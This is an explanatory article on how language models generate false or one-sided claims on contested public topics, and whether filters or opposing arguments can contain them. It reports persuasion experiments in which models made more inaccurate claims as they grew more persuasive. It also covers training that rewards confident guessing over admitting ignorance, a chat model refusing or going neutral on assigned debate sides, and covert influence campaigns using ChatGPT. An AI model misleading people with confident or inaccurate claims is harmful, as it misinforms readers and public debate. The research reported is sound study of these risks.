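# False and One-Sided Claims Written by Language Models on Contested Public Topics, and Whether Detectors Can Filter Them

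## Claims, contested topics and the worry about machine-written argument

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. When asked about a public dispute, such as whether a country should ban lotteries, it can write short, fluent arguments for either side in almost any quantity. Many of these arguments are sound, but some are false, and others mislead by leaving out whatever counts against them. Since 2019, researchers have worried about what so many easily produced arguments could do to public debate. They hope to limit the harm partly with software that screens out bad claims and partly by letting readers see both sides.

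### What a language model does

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text. GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI built, learned from 8 million web pages. Its only task in training, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), was to predict the next word from all the words before it. A model trained this way can assign a probability to any text. For a text of n words, x₁ to xₙ, that probability is the product

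p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

in which each factor is the chance of one word given everything that precedes it. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.)

The software writes from left to right, starting from an opening supplied by the user, called the prompt. At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one of the likelier words at random and adds it to the text. Because the pick is random, the same prompt can produce a different text each time.

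This procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. It often produces true statements because people write many of them, but common falsehoods are also likely strings of words. GPT-2 also made cruder mistakes, such as the passages OpenAI mentioned about fires burning under water. Companies now train their models further to follow instructions and answer questions, but the models usually still generate text one token at a time.

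### Claims and stances

A claim is a short assertion that takes a side on a debated topic. Its stance is whether it supports or opposes the proposal under debate. These are working definitions, and scholars have never fully agreed on them. In the 1950s, the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described a claim as an "assertion that deserves our attention". *What is the Essence of a Claim?* (2017) compared six collections of labelled arguments and found that their compilers had quite different ideas of what a claim was.

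People who build debating software have mostly used a narrower definition of a claim. *An Empirical Evaluation of various Deep Learning Architectures for Bi-Sequence Classification Tasks* (2016) defines a claim as a general and usually concise statement that directly supports or contests the motion, and evidence as whatever directly supports the claim. *WIBA* (2024) defines an argument as having both a claim and a premise, meaning a reason for the claim. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) uses a version of the same idea in a prompt for a language model that sorts claims. A sentence must stand on its own and express a clear stance to count as a claim, so being about the topic is not enough.

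In *The workweek is the best time to start a family*, Gretz, Bilu and colleagues at IBM Research (2020) had GPT-2 write sentences on debate topics and asked annotators to judge them. For the proposal that "we should abandon democracy", the model wrote that a proper democracy is good for the country, which is a claim against the proposal. For a proposal to lower the drinking age, it wrote that the age of majority in the country had fallen to 18. Someone might well write that sentence, and it relates to the topic, but it isn't a claim because it takes no side.

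The annotators also judged whether each sentence was plausible, by which Gretz and colleagues meant that a person might make the claim, whether or not it was true. The sentence in the paper's title failed this test. The model had produced it in response to a proposal for a longer working week. Annotators agreed much more on stance than on plausibility. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.81 for stance and 0.37 for plausibility.

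A claim's stance also depends on the exact proposal. "Lotteries pay for schools" counts against a ban on lotteries and in favour of a subsidy for them. A program that misidentifies the proposal will therefore get the stance wrong. *WIBA* addresses this by having software first identify what a claim is about, since writers often don't state the topic.

### Disputes over facts, values and policy

A contested topic is a public question on which people disagree about facts, values or policy. The IBM experiments supply an example of each.

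GPT-2 generated the claim that flu vaccination leads to more serious health complications. This is a question of fact, which evidence can settle, at least in principle, however strongly people feel about it. The professional debater who checked the claim for Gretz and colleagues marked it as false and as common in public discussion. GPT-2 also generated the claim that the gender pay gap is unfair, which is a dispute over values. Two people can accept the same wage figures and still disagree about that claim because they have different ideas of fairness.

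Whether to increase the use of telemedicine, medical care at a distance, is a policy dispute, meaning a dispute about what someone should do. Policy disputes usually contain disagreements about both facts and values. People may disagree about how often doctors miss a diagnosis over a video link, which is a factual question. They may also disagree about how many missed diagnoses a society should accept in return for easier access, which is a question of values that data on telemedicine cannot answer.

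The distinction between factual claims and value judgements matters for any attempt to remove bad claims, because a value judgement cannot be false in the same sense as a factual claim. It is also hard to apply sentence by sentence. When Gretz and colleagues asked annotators to sort 400 generated claims into factual ones and opinions, agreement was only 0.25, partly because one sentence can contain both. In one generated text, the opinion that chain stores should not be abandoned rests on the factual claim that they keep a community supplied with goods.

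### Finding claims and writing them

Argument mining is the automated search for arguments in text that people have already written. The software separates argumentative passages from the rest, identifies their components, such as claims, and works out how these are related. One collection that the IBM group used came from some 400 million newspaper articles. After manual review, it contained 55,024 claims on 192 topics.

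Claim generation takes a proposal as its only input and produces a concise assertion for or against it. Gretz and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on existing claims to do this, then tested it on 96 topics that were not in the fine-tuning data.

A reader can trace a mined claim to its author, date and place of publication and see what the author had to support it, but a generated claim has no such history. Generated claims are also not usually copies of mined ones. When the IBM group compared 169 generated claims with newspaper claims on the same topics, only 20 had a close match in meaning.

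Users can also control the output quite precisely. In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) built a model that takes a topic, a side and an aspect of the topic. Given nuclear energy, the side against and the word "cancer", it produced a sentence that began "Studies show" and claimed that people who live beside nuclear plants have a higher risk of cancer. The instruction named no study, and the model doesn't look anything up when it writes. Schiller and colleagues wanted to help people who struggle to find and phrase arguments, and they also used the output to train better stance classifiers, but a propagandist could use the same controls.

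### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

That fear was already more than a year old. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model, fearing it would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. Its concern was largely that generating such material by program would make disinformation campaigns cheaper than writing it by hand. OpenAI released a much smaller version for researchers and said it did not know whether withholding the rest was the right decision, since other groups could build the same thing. In May it moved to what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time in between to study the effects. It released the medium-sized model that the IBM group later used that month.

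*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), also published in May 2019, offered evidence that readers might trust such text. It introduced Grover, a model that writes a whole news article from details such as a headline and the name of a news site. The paper used "neural fake news" to mean machine-written propaganda that imitates the style of real news. Grover rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, and crowd workers rated both versions. The average trustworthiness rating was 2.19 for the originals and 2.42 for Grover's versions, on a scale that ended at 3. For ordinary news, the human-written articles scored higher than Grover's. The raters judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which Zellers and colleagues acknowledged leans toward style, so a high score did not mean that readers had checked the content or even believed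 it.

OpenAI reported a similar result in August. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, much as a propagandist would, so the figure reflects the work of both a human and a model. By November OpenAI had released the full model, partly because readers rated its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already in circulation (6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72). Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda for a chosen ideology, but OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

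Little had changed by May 2020, when GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, appeared. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that OpenAI had monitored forums where people discuss misinformation tactics and computer fraud. OpenAI found talk of misuse, which rose and fell with press coverage, but no successful deployment. Brown and colleagues thought unreliability was part of the reason. If a propaganda bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to read everything it produces, which limits the scale of the operation. They suspected that models would eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious users.

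Early evidence that machine-written text changes people's views was weaker than the evidence that people find it credible. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) ran three experiments with GPT-2 news stories about foreign policy. People were largely unable to tell machine text from human text, but reading it did little to change their views on policy.

Nearly all of this work dealt with fake news articles, which deceive partly through their masthead, byline and house style. A claim on its own can deceive without these. For example, a campaigner can put the sentence about nuclear plants and cancer into a speech or leaflet under their own name, and the audience then has only the content to judge.

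### The IBM ethical note

Gretz and colleagues end their paper with a one-paragraph ethical note. They warn that someone could use argument generation to automatically produce "a variety of false assertions" about a topic. They also raise a concern from earlier research that GPT-2 is more biased toward some demographic groups than others.

The IBM group responds to both concerns by calling for more study. They argue that researchers need to recognise and understand the properties of generated text, and they offer the paper as a contribution to that. As far as they knew, nobody had applied GPT-2 to argumentation before, so they also expected the work to expose the faults of such systems. Zellers and colleagues had defended Grover on similar grounds, citing the computer security principle that building a defence starts with investigating the attack. The IBM group had the professional debater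 check a sample of the factual claims, and concluded that such claims were "often, but certainly not always, factually true". They describe telling valid factual statements from invalid ones in machine-written text as a new front in fact verification, the field that judges claims against evidence.

Gretz and colleagues end the note with the reassurance that the system can generate arguments on both sides of a topic, and so "if one side is misrepresented, it would be easily uncovered". They give this one sentence and no experiment. It is unclear whether "misrepresented" means that the claims made for a side are false, or that they are a poor sample of what its supporters think. It is also unclear whether the misrepresentation would be uncovered by an ordinary reader, an opponent who knows the subject, or another program. The idea is familiar from courtrooms and debating societies, where each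 side has every reason to catch the other out.

The note therefore raises two practical questions. The first is whether a filter, a program that scores each generated text and discards those that score badly, can remove the false and misleading claims and keep the rest. The second is whether people who see claims from both sides will notice when one is false or misleading.

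## How a language model produces claims for one side

How well a filter or an opposing claim works depends partly on the kinds of bad claims it has to address. The IBM generator is small by current standards, but it is a good system to study closely because Gretz and colleagues described each step of building it and had people judge its output.

### Training GPT-2 to write claims

Gretz and colleagues started from the medium-sized GPT-2, which could already write general English prose and has 355 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To make it write claims, they trained it further on examples that each contained a debate topic, a separator and a claim someone had made about the topic. After enough examples, the model gave a high probability to claim-like text when its input was a topic followed by the separator.

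They kept two versions for most of their tests. The newspaper version was trained on the 55,024 newspaper claims and produced texts of about 12 tokens on average. The other was trained on 10,669 arguments that annotators in an earlier project had rated highly, and its texts were about twice as long.

Neither version accepts a stance as input. The training pairs included claims for and against each proposal, so whether a new claim is for or against a proposal depends on random sampling during generation. Someone who wants claims for one side has to generate a batch and sort it by side.

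Two settings control those random choices. GPT-2 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens at each step. Most of them would make no sense, but their small probabilities add up, so a program that picked from the whole list would sometimes write nonsense. Top-k sampling removes these unlikely tokens. With k set to 40, as here, the program keeps only the 40 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.

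The other setting, temperature, changes how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, then at temperature T the program uses

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T).

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's token probabilities are unchanged. The IBM group used 0.7 to get readable, coherent text that still varied between attempts. At that setting, a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes about 27 times as likely. Both settings favour common wording over rare wording, regardless of whether the resulting sentence is true.

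The generator also wrote more plausible texts when given some context. Gretz and colleagues trained new versions in which the first sentence of the topic's Wikipedia page came before the topic. They tested these on 35 topics used for design decisions, which were separate from the 96 in the final test. For the newspaper version, the share of plausible texts rose from 76.6% to 85.1%, and the share that were plausible and also took a side rose from 66.3% to 73.1%. Without the extra sentence, the model had responded to a proposal to subsidise a human mission to Mars with "The human condition is the greatest human achievement". When the sentence was added, annotators found every text on that topic plausible. The other version's share of plausible texts rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, but slightly fewer of its texts were plausible and also took a side.

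The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article usually defines its subject. It can keep a model on topic, but it rarely contains evidence for or against a policy, so there is little reason to expect it to make the claims more accurate. In the final test, after a filter picked 7 of every 20 texts, 79.5% of the newspaper version's output was plausible and took a side.

### What the plausibility test measured

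Seven annotators judged whether each text was plausible, considering grammar, clarity and common sense, without seeing the topic. A text passed if at least 70% of them, meaning five or more, called it plausible.

"The workweek is the best time to start a family" is grammatical, but it failed because it joins two things that have no sensible connection. The IBM group examined 51 implausible texts from the final test and found this kind of fault in more than half. Some linked unrelated ideas, and others linked related ideas oddly, as in the claim that LGBT adoption is a critical component of a child's life. The rest mostly had clumsy phrasing or bad grammar.

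In one example, the annotators' instructions say to accept the claim "global warming does not harm the environment", even though they call it probably false. In another, they say to reject the claim that making blood donation free would improve primary care, because donation is already free and nobody proposes making it so. Annotators will therefore accept a false claim that people often repeat more easily than a new one that sounds strange.

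### How many of the claims were true

To check accuracy, Gretz and colleagues took 200 texts from each version that had already been judged to be plausible and to take a side. Annotators classed 46 of the newspaper version's texts and 70 of the other version's as factual. The professional debater then labelled a random sample of those.

Of the 23 claims sampled from the newspaper version, 13 were true, 4 were false, and 6 were mixed or not really factual. Of the 40 from the other version, 21 were true, 3 were false, and 16 were mixed or not really factual.

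These samples are too small to give a reliable error rate. Four in 23 is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 37%. For 3 in 40, or 7.5%, it runs from about 3% to 20%. The ranges overlap too much to tell which version is more accurate. They also account only for chance in the sampling, not mistakes in labelling, and a single debater supplied all the labels. Some claims were easy to judge, such as the claim that speed limits are designed to reduce road deaths. But the debater also accepted a claim that rat poisons have links to Parkinson's disease, Alzheimer's disease and migraines, which is hard to judge without reading the medical research.

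Three of the seven false claims were already common in public debate: one about flu vaccination, one linking polyamory to sexual risk, and one predicting that the alternative vote, a system in which voters rank candidates, would disenfranchise people. The model had probably learned these errors, or similar ones, from people.

GPT-2's training data predated the COVID-19 pandemic and so contained little relevant material. In a small experiment in spring 2020, the IBM group used the model to generate 20 texts on whether to subsidise the development of COVID-19 drugs, and only 4 were coherent and relevant. Many of the others were about HIV or opioids. On compulsory face masks, 12 of 20 were usable, presumably because people had discussed masks during earlier outbreaks. One of the four usable texts on drugs included the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine, which did not yet exist, would be very effective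 compared with other vaccines. The prediction turned out to be fairly accurate, but it was not based on evidence, and the model could as easily have generated the opposite.

### New claims and old ones

Gretz and colleagues found that 20 of 169 generated claims closely matched newspaper claims. They used a second language model to score how similar two sentences were in meaning, paired each generated claim with the most similar newspaper claim on the same topics, and counted a score of at least 0.75 as a match. Claims with opposite meanings could also match. For example, "Natural gas has positive effects on the environment" matched a newspaper claim that its effect can be negative.

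The other 149 claims were therefore new relative to one collection of newspaper claims. GPT-2 was also trained on millions of web pages, and the test does not show whether the same ideas appeared there. The researchers examined 100 of the short claims and judged that 54 would fit almost any topic, such as claims that something "has failed" or "is unfair".

Annotators rated familiar claims more highly. Of the 20 generated claims that had a match, 19 were plausible and took a side, compared with roughly two-thirds of all 169. The annotators also compared each generated claim with its nearest newspaper claim and judged which one most people would rather use in a discussion. They preferred the newspaper claim in 71 pairs and the generated one in 57, and were nearly evenly split on the other 41. Among the 20 close matches, they preferred GPT-2's wording in 13, so even in 2020 the model could sometimes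 express a familiar point better than the newspaper had.

### Choosing the side, the aspect and the audience

Schiller and colleagues built a system whose output did not need to be sorted by stance. They used CTRL, a language model with 1.63 billion parameters, already trained to follow short labels at the start of a text. The researchers collected documents on eight topics from the web and from the discussion site Reddit. Classifiers then identified the arguments, the side each one took and the aspects it discussed, such as cost or waste. During training, each group of arguments came after a label giving its topic, side and aspect, so the model learned the probability of each word given the earlier words and the label.

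The labels worked well on those eight topics. The requested aspect appeared in 79% of the arguments from the model trained on Reddit and 74% of those from the model trained on web pages, but in only 8% when the researchers left aspects out of the training labels. Two experts found 83% of a sample fluent. They judged a third of the generated arguments at least as persuasive as human arguments from debate websites, though they often disagreed with each other. On a topic outside the eight, the model only repeated the topic words.

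None of these tests measured whether the claims were true, and the published examples suggest that accuracy suffered. Schiller and colleagues wrote an argument against nuclear energy, that the waste stays radioactive for thousands of years, and asked the model for replies on the other side. One reply was that the radioactivity is no problem because it will decay "in about 300 years or so". Much of the most intense radioactivity does fade over a few centuries, but spent fuel also contains plutonium-239, which takes about 24,000 years to lose half of its radioactivity. Another reply on the same side contained praise for storage that protects people from the waste for thousands of years. Each reply fits its instruction, but if the first were right, the waste would not seem to need protection for that long.

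Researchers also tried to fit claims to an audience. In *Belief-based Generation of Argumentative Claims*, Alshomary, Chen and colleagues (2021) described a person's beliefs by their positions on up to 48 public issues, taken from profiles on a debating website. They compiled a list of typical words for each position, and as GPT-2 wrote, their program steered it towards words from the lists for that person's positions. Given the topic of whaling and a person who favours environmental protection, the model wrote that whaling is dangerous and cruel, whereas without the information about the person's beliefs it wrote that whaling is a sport.

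The results were modest. Annotators read 90 claims and tried to identify which position the person held on a related issue. For claims written using word lists that the researchers had cleaned by hand, the annotators were right in 45% of cases and wrong in 26%. For claims written with no information about the person, they were right in 44% and wrong in 34%. For claims written using automatically compiled lists, they were right in only 37%. The experiment did not test whether the claims persuaded anyone.

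The paper presents the whaling claim as a success, but the claim also includes the false statement that the captured animals die by "being eaten alive". The evaluation covered only whether a claim was informative and revealed the right position.

### From special training to plain instructions

All of these systems needed training data made for the purpose. Later models that follow instructions, called chat models, mostly removed that need, although early ones did not always argue the side that users gave them. In *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked several chat models to support an assigned position on 80 topics. GPT-4, another OpenAI model, read each response without knowing the assigned side and estimated how much of it supported each position.

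Llama 2 Chat, from the American company Meta, kept to the assigned side only 31% to 33% of the time, depending on its size. Li and colleagues attributed this to safety training that made it refuse or give neutral answers. Vicuna, a chat model with lighter restrictions, kept to its side about 85% of the time. In one of its failures, a user with religious objections asked for a case against compulsory organ donation, and Vicuna wrote in favour of donation. Li and colleagues then had two copies of a chat model debate 630 other topics and trained a model on the resulting statements. The trained model kept to its side 97% of the time.

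By late 2025, widely used models would usually argue for one side when asked, without extra training. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested six chat models, including two made by Anthropic, on 1,350 pairs of requests about American politics. Each pair approached one topic from opposite political positions. Some requests asked the model to argue for a view or write a persuasive essay, while others asked for analysis, stories or jokes. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. One model acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses, and the other five did so in 35% or fewer.

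The last figure covers all kinds of requests, not only persuasive essays, and another Claude model did the grading. People who ask for a persuasive essay also usually want the other side left out. Still, the results show that a user can get a case for either side of most American political disputes just by asking, and that it will often have no caveats.

Models respond differently to requests to argue for something false, and some refuse because of how a user plans to spread the text. When Anthropic tested its 2026 model Claude Mythos 5.1, the model helped with ordinary messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised the campaign's accounts as independent people.

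### Why training rewards plausible text

The first stage of training does not directly favor true sentences over false ones. For each piece of training text x, the model receives a penalty of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model assigns to the text. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence that appears a thousand times in the data counts a thousand times. Training a model further on debate claims, as the IBM group did, uses the same kind of objective on text that people wrote to win arguments.

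Cleaner data would help, but it would not solve the problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that a model can be expected to produce some errors even if everything it reads is true. ("Hallucination" is the field's word for a confident, plausible falsehood.) Their argument compares writing with a simpler task, which is telling valid statements from errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. If the sorting goes wrong at the rate e, then the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least

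2e − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that the model might plausibly write. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training tends to keep δ small.

A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. If the birthday never appears in the training text, the model cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones better than chance. Then e is about one half and, by the bound, the model will get nearly every such birthday wrong unless it declines to answer. A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training text. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

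Percentages, dates and the findings of particular studies can make an argument look well supported. Like birthdays, they usually follow no pattern from which a model could work them out, and each has many wrong alternatives that look just as plausible. The theorem does not apply to value judgements, because it requires a clear line between valid statements and errors.

Kalai and colleagues note that later training reduces the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, errors that a model copies directly from the text it was first trained on. Guessing has been harder to remove. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

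Some researchers blame false claims on the way developers score models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Human feedback can push in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so training on their ratings can reward a convincing invention over an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. Someone who asks for arguments in favour of their own view is likely to want both confidence and agreement.

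Researchers disagree about how far better training could reduce hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a system could avoid it by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else. There is also evidence that larger models can estimate fairly accurately whether an answer is right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model may therefore have usable information about which of its claims are doubtful, even when its text gives no sign of doubt.

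Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward models for using that information. A model might be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, then gain 1 point for a right answer, get 0 for "I don't know" and lose 9 for a wrong answer. This scoring suits questions with an answer key. To apply it to a persuasive essay, which has no answer key, a grader would first have to pick out the essay's factual claims and check each one.

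## The argument that generated claims harm public debate

Models can write false and misleading claims in quantity, but these do little damage to public debate if nobody reads or believes them. The usual argument for harm needs four premises: one-sided text is now cheap to produce in any volume, it changes people's opinions, it reaches people in ordinary life, and opposing voices do not cancel its effect. These factors roughly multiply, so if any one of them is close to zero, the harm is too.

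Researchers have tested the second premise in experiments with tens of thousands of people. The evidence on the third and fourth is more limited and comes mostly from surveys, news stories and AI companies' reports about users they have banned.

### One-sided text is cheap

A propagandist can now ask a chatbot to argue one side of an issue, without having to train a model as the IBM group did. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that the company banned for covert propaganda. The first group posed as Americans from various backgrounds and wrote short comments blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought its operators worked at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second group criticised American tariffs and technology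 policy. Its operators asked for comments in bulk, in a colloquial tone and under a character limit, and wanted text in English, Chinese, Italian and Japanese. One operator called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

Much of this text was one-sided rather than clearly false. The operators posted the data-centre comments beside links to genuine news stories and played on existing worries about energy prices. They deceived readers mainly about who was speaking. A related network on X spread a clearly false claim about a breach of ChatGPT users' data, but OpenAI's models do not seem to have written those posts.

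Election campaigns have also taken up AI. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), an article from China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports figures from the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising. By October 2026 the project had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. It thought its total was almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. The figures measure how widely campaigns use AI rather than how often they mislead, since an AI-generated advertisement need not be false.

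The text is almost certainly cheap to produce, but that may not matter much, because campaigns have rarely failed for lack of words. It is harder and more expensive to get people to see the words, through paid advertising or through accounts that platforms leave alone and readers trust. The Chinese operators knew this. They asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that were largely about building lifelike personas, keeping backup accounts, buying Facebook advertisements and avoiding detection. They also asked for code to automate logins, so AI can make distribution somewhat cheaper too, but it can't give an account a following.

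### Experiments on changing opinions

The GPT-2 news stories that Kreps, McCain and Brundage tested did little to change readers' views on policy. Newer models have much larger effects, at least in experiments. The biggest set of experiments, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political issues and 19 language models.

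Participants first rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then had a text conversation with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in points on the scale. Participants had to complete only two turns to be paid, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

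Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message (2.9 points) when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive (3.6 points) with GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model. These differences imply that the messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points, which is most of the effect of a conversation. This matters for claims like those the IBM group generated, which people are more likely to see in a post or a leaflet than in a chat.

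Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what made some models more persuasive than others. A larger model, trained with ten times as much computing power, moved opinion by only about 1.6 points more. Later training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, similar in size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

Personalisation, which many people fear most, added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers tried three methods, including giving the model a participant's initial rating and reasons, and training models on people's age, ideology and party. None added as much as 1 point.

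A cheaper technique worked better on small models. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then had it choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older of the two GPT-4o versions. A propagandist could therefore avoid the large companies' safeguards without giving up much persuasive power.

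The team also compared eight sets of instructions for the model, including ones to tell stories, appeal to the listener's morals or ask sympathetic questions. The most effective was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

This result led the researchers to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Claim density also accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

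The instructions and training that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. Fact-checking software, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In those conditions, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, so the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about one to between six and seven. The errors looked more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the extra persuasion.

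### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people, which the 2025 experiments had not done. It used 18,978 conversations and a similar rating scale. The control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from randomly recruited members of the public to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI beat every human group, including the debaters, who chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for doing well against it.

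| Persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

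The AI's main advantage was that it wrote more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Short posts and timed speeches remove much of this advantage, so the result is no reason to expect AI to beat a good human writer in those formats.

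The team also tested behaviour by having participants talk to an AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could then donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

### Whether facts do the persuading

Hackenburg and colleagues think claim density explains much of the AI's lead. The unrestricted AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

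This explanation warrants caution because slowing the AI changed its speed, length and number of claims all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The tie is also slightly hard to reconcile with the claim-density account, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, judging by the size of their improvement, but were as persuasive as an AI that made 12. In an analysis that included the slowed AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than their number of claims would predict, although that difference was just short of statistical significance.

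*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) presents a larger challenge. The study tested seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 19,145 Americans, using two issues, a $15 minimum wage and lower college fees for illegal immigrants who live in the state. It used the same instructions to provide facts that had worked best in the 2025 experiments, but found no overall benefit. The instructions raised the persuasive effect of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17 to 20 percentage points but lowered that of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 to 11.

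(These percentages are not comparable with the earlier points. Chen and colleagues counted how many people ended up on the model's side of the issue, whereas the British experiments measured average movement along a scale.)

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate each conversation for ten styles of persuasion. Heavy use of sources and numbers had almost no association with opinion change. Suggesting an action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest association. The researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind. The newer models may also have used plenty of facts without being told to, since they wrote a median of 757 words per conversation. The British results support the idea that giving people a lot of material helps to persuade them, but nobody has shown that the number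 of factual claims causes the effect.

The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign material. On the immigration question, conversations with them increased support by 20 percentage points on average, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds increased it by 13.5. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because a conversation of several hundred words takes up much more of a person's attention than a short video. Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok was the least.

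Older evidence suggested that AI and people were about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, though results varied a lot between studies. Their search ended in May 2025, so the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. The later experiments tested stronger models in conversation, the format that suits them best.

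The harm argument does not require models to be more persuasive than paid human writers. If a model is equally persuasive and far cheaper, a campaign can buy more persuasion for the same money.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. For the 2026 study, the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The increase in donations had also disappeared when the team tested for it again after about four and a half months.

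Most of the change is therefore temporary. But the part that remains suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for most of a year.

### Reaching people outside experiments

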